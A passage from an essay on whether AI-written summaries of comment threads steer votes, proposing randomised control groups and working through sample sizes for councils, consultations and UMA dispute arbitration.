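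A resident who reads five random comments out of 40 has a 12.5 per cent chance of seeing the one about ambulances. The chance may be lower if the site shows the most popular comments first. A summary that mentions ambulances a quarter of the time would give that resident a better chance of learning about them. Public consultations have a similar problem, since Consultation Guru reports a complaint that a few personally affected residents dominate many planning consultations. Removing the summary wouldn't restore independent judgement either, because Wikipedia's voters were writing "per above" long before language models could summarise a thread.

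### Measuring steering with a random control group

An organisation can measure how much its summaries affect votes by withholding them from some voters at random, as Xu and colleagues did with their search pages. In a real vote, the organiser could mark the two groups' ballots differently and count them separately, which would keep individual votes secret.

The main obstacle is the number of voters. To detect a shift of size d in a yes-or-no vote, each group needs about:

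n = 2p(1 − p)(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here p is the share who would vote yes without the summary, 1.96 corresponds to a significance level of 5 per cent, and 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a shift that really exists. For a 5-point shift from 50 per cent:

n = 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 7.84 / 0.0025 ≈ 1,570

| Shift from 50% | Voters needed per group |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 9,800 |
| 5 points | 1,570 |
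| 10 points | 390 |
| 20 points | 100 |

These figures assume that everyone in the summary group reads the summary. If only a quarter do, a 5-point effect on readers becomes an average shift of 1.25 points, and the test needs 16 times as many voters, or about 25,000 per group. If neighbours discuss the summary with each other, the measured difference will shrink further.

The test needs fewer people if it asks how strongly they support the closure, on a fine scale, instead of counting votes. If support follows a bell curve, detecting the same shift takes about 990 people per group. If the organiser also recorded everyone's view beforehand, and those views have a correlation of 0.8 with the later ones, about 360 per group are enough. But recording views first is also a safeguard, and it may weaken the effect that the test is meant to measure.

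Small bodies have to pool many decisions to detect a summary's effect. A council of 15 would need about 210 votes to collect the 3,140 ballots required to detect a 5-point shift, even if every ballot were independent. Councillors who see the summary will also talk to those who don't. The council could avoid this by giving the summary to everyone or no one on each decision, but ballots on the same question tend to go the same way. With a correlation of 0.3 between them, the council would need about 1,090 decisions, which is more than most councils will make on important matters.

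UMA is better placed to detect a shift in outcomes because it settles so many disputes. Its votes are often nearly unanimous, so each dispute counts as little more than one observation. Detecting a 5-point shift from 50 per cent would therefore take about 3,140 disputes, which UMA could collect in about a year at the rate Polymarket sent markets to arbitration in early 2026.

Pooling the results can also hide the summaries' influence. Some summaries will favour "yes" and others "no", and if both kinds influence voters equally, the average shift could be zero even though every summary changed votes. Before the vote, independent raters should therefore record which way each summary leans, so that the organiser can count movement in that direction.

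Voters may have shifted because they learned about the ambulances from the summary, so a shift doesn't prove harm. The organiser could give a third group a summary that a person has carefully checked against the comments. If the model's summary moves votes but the checked one doesn't, something the model got wrong probably caused the shift.
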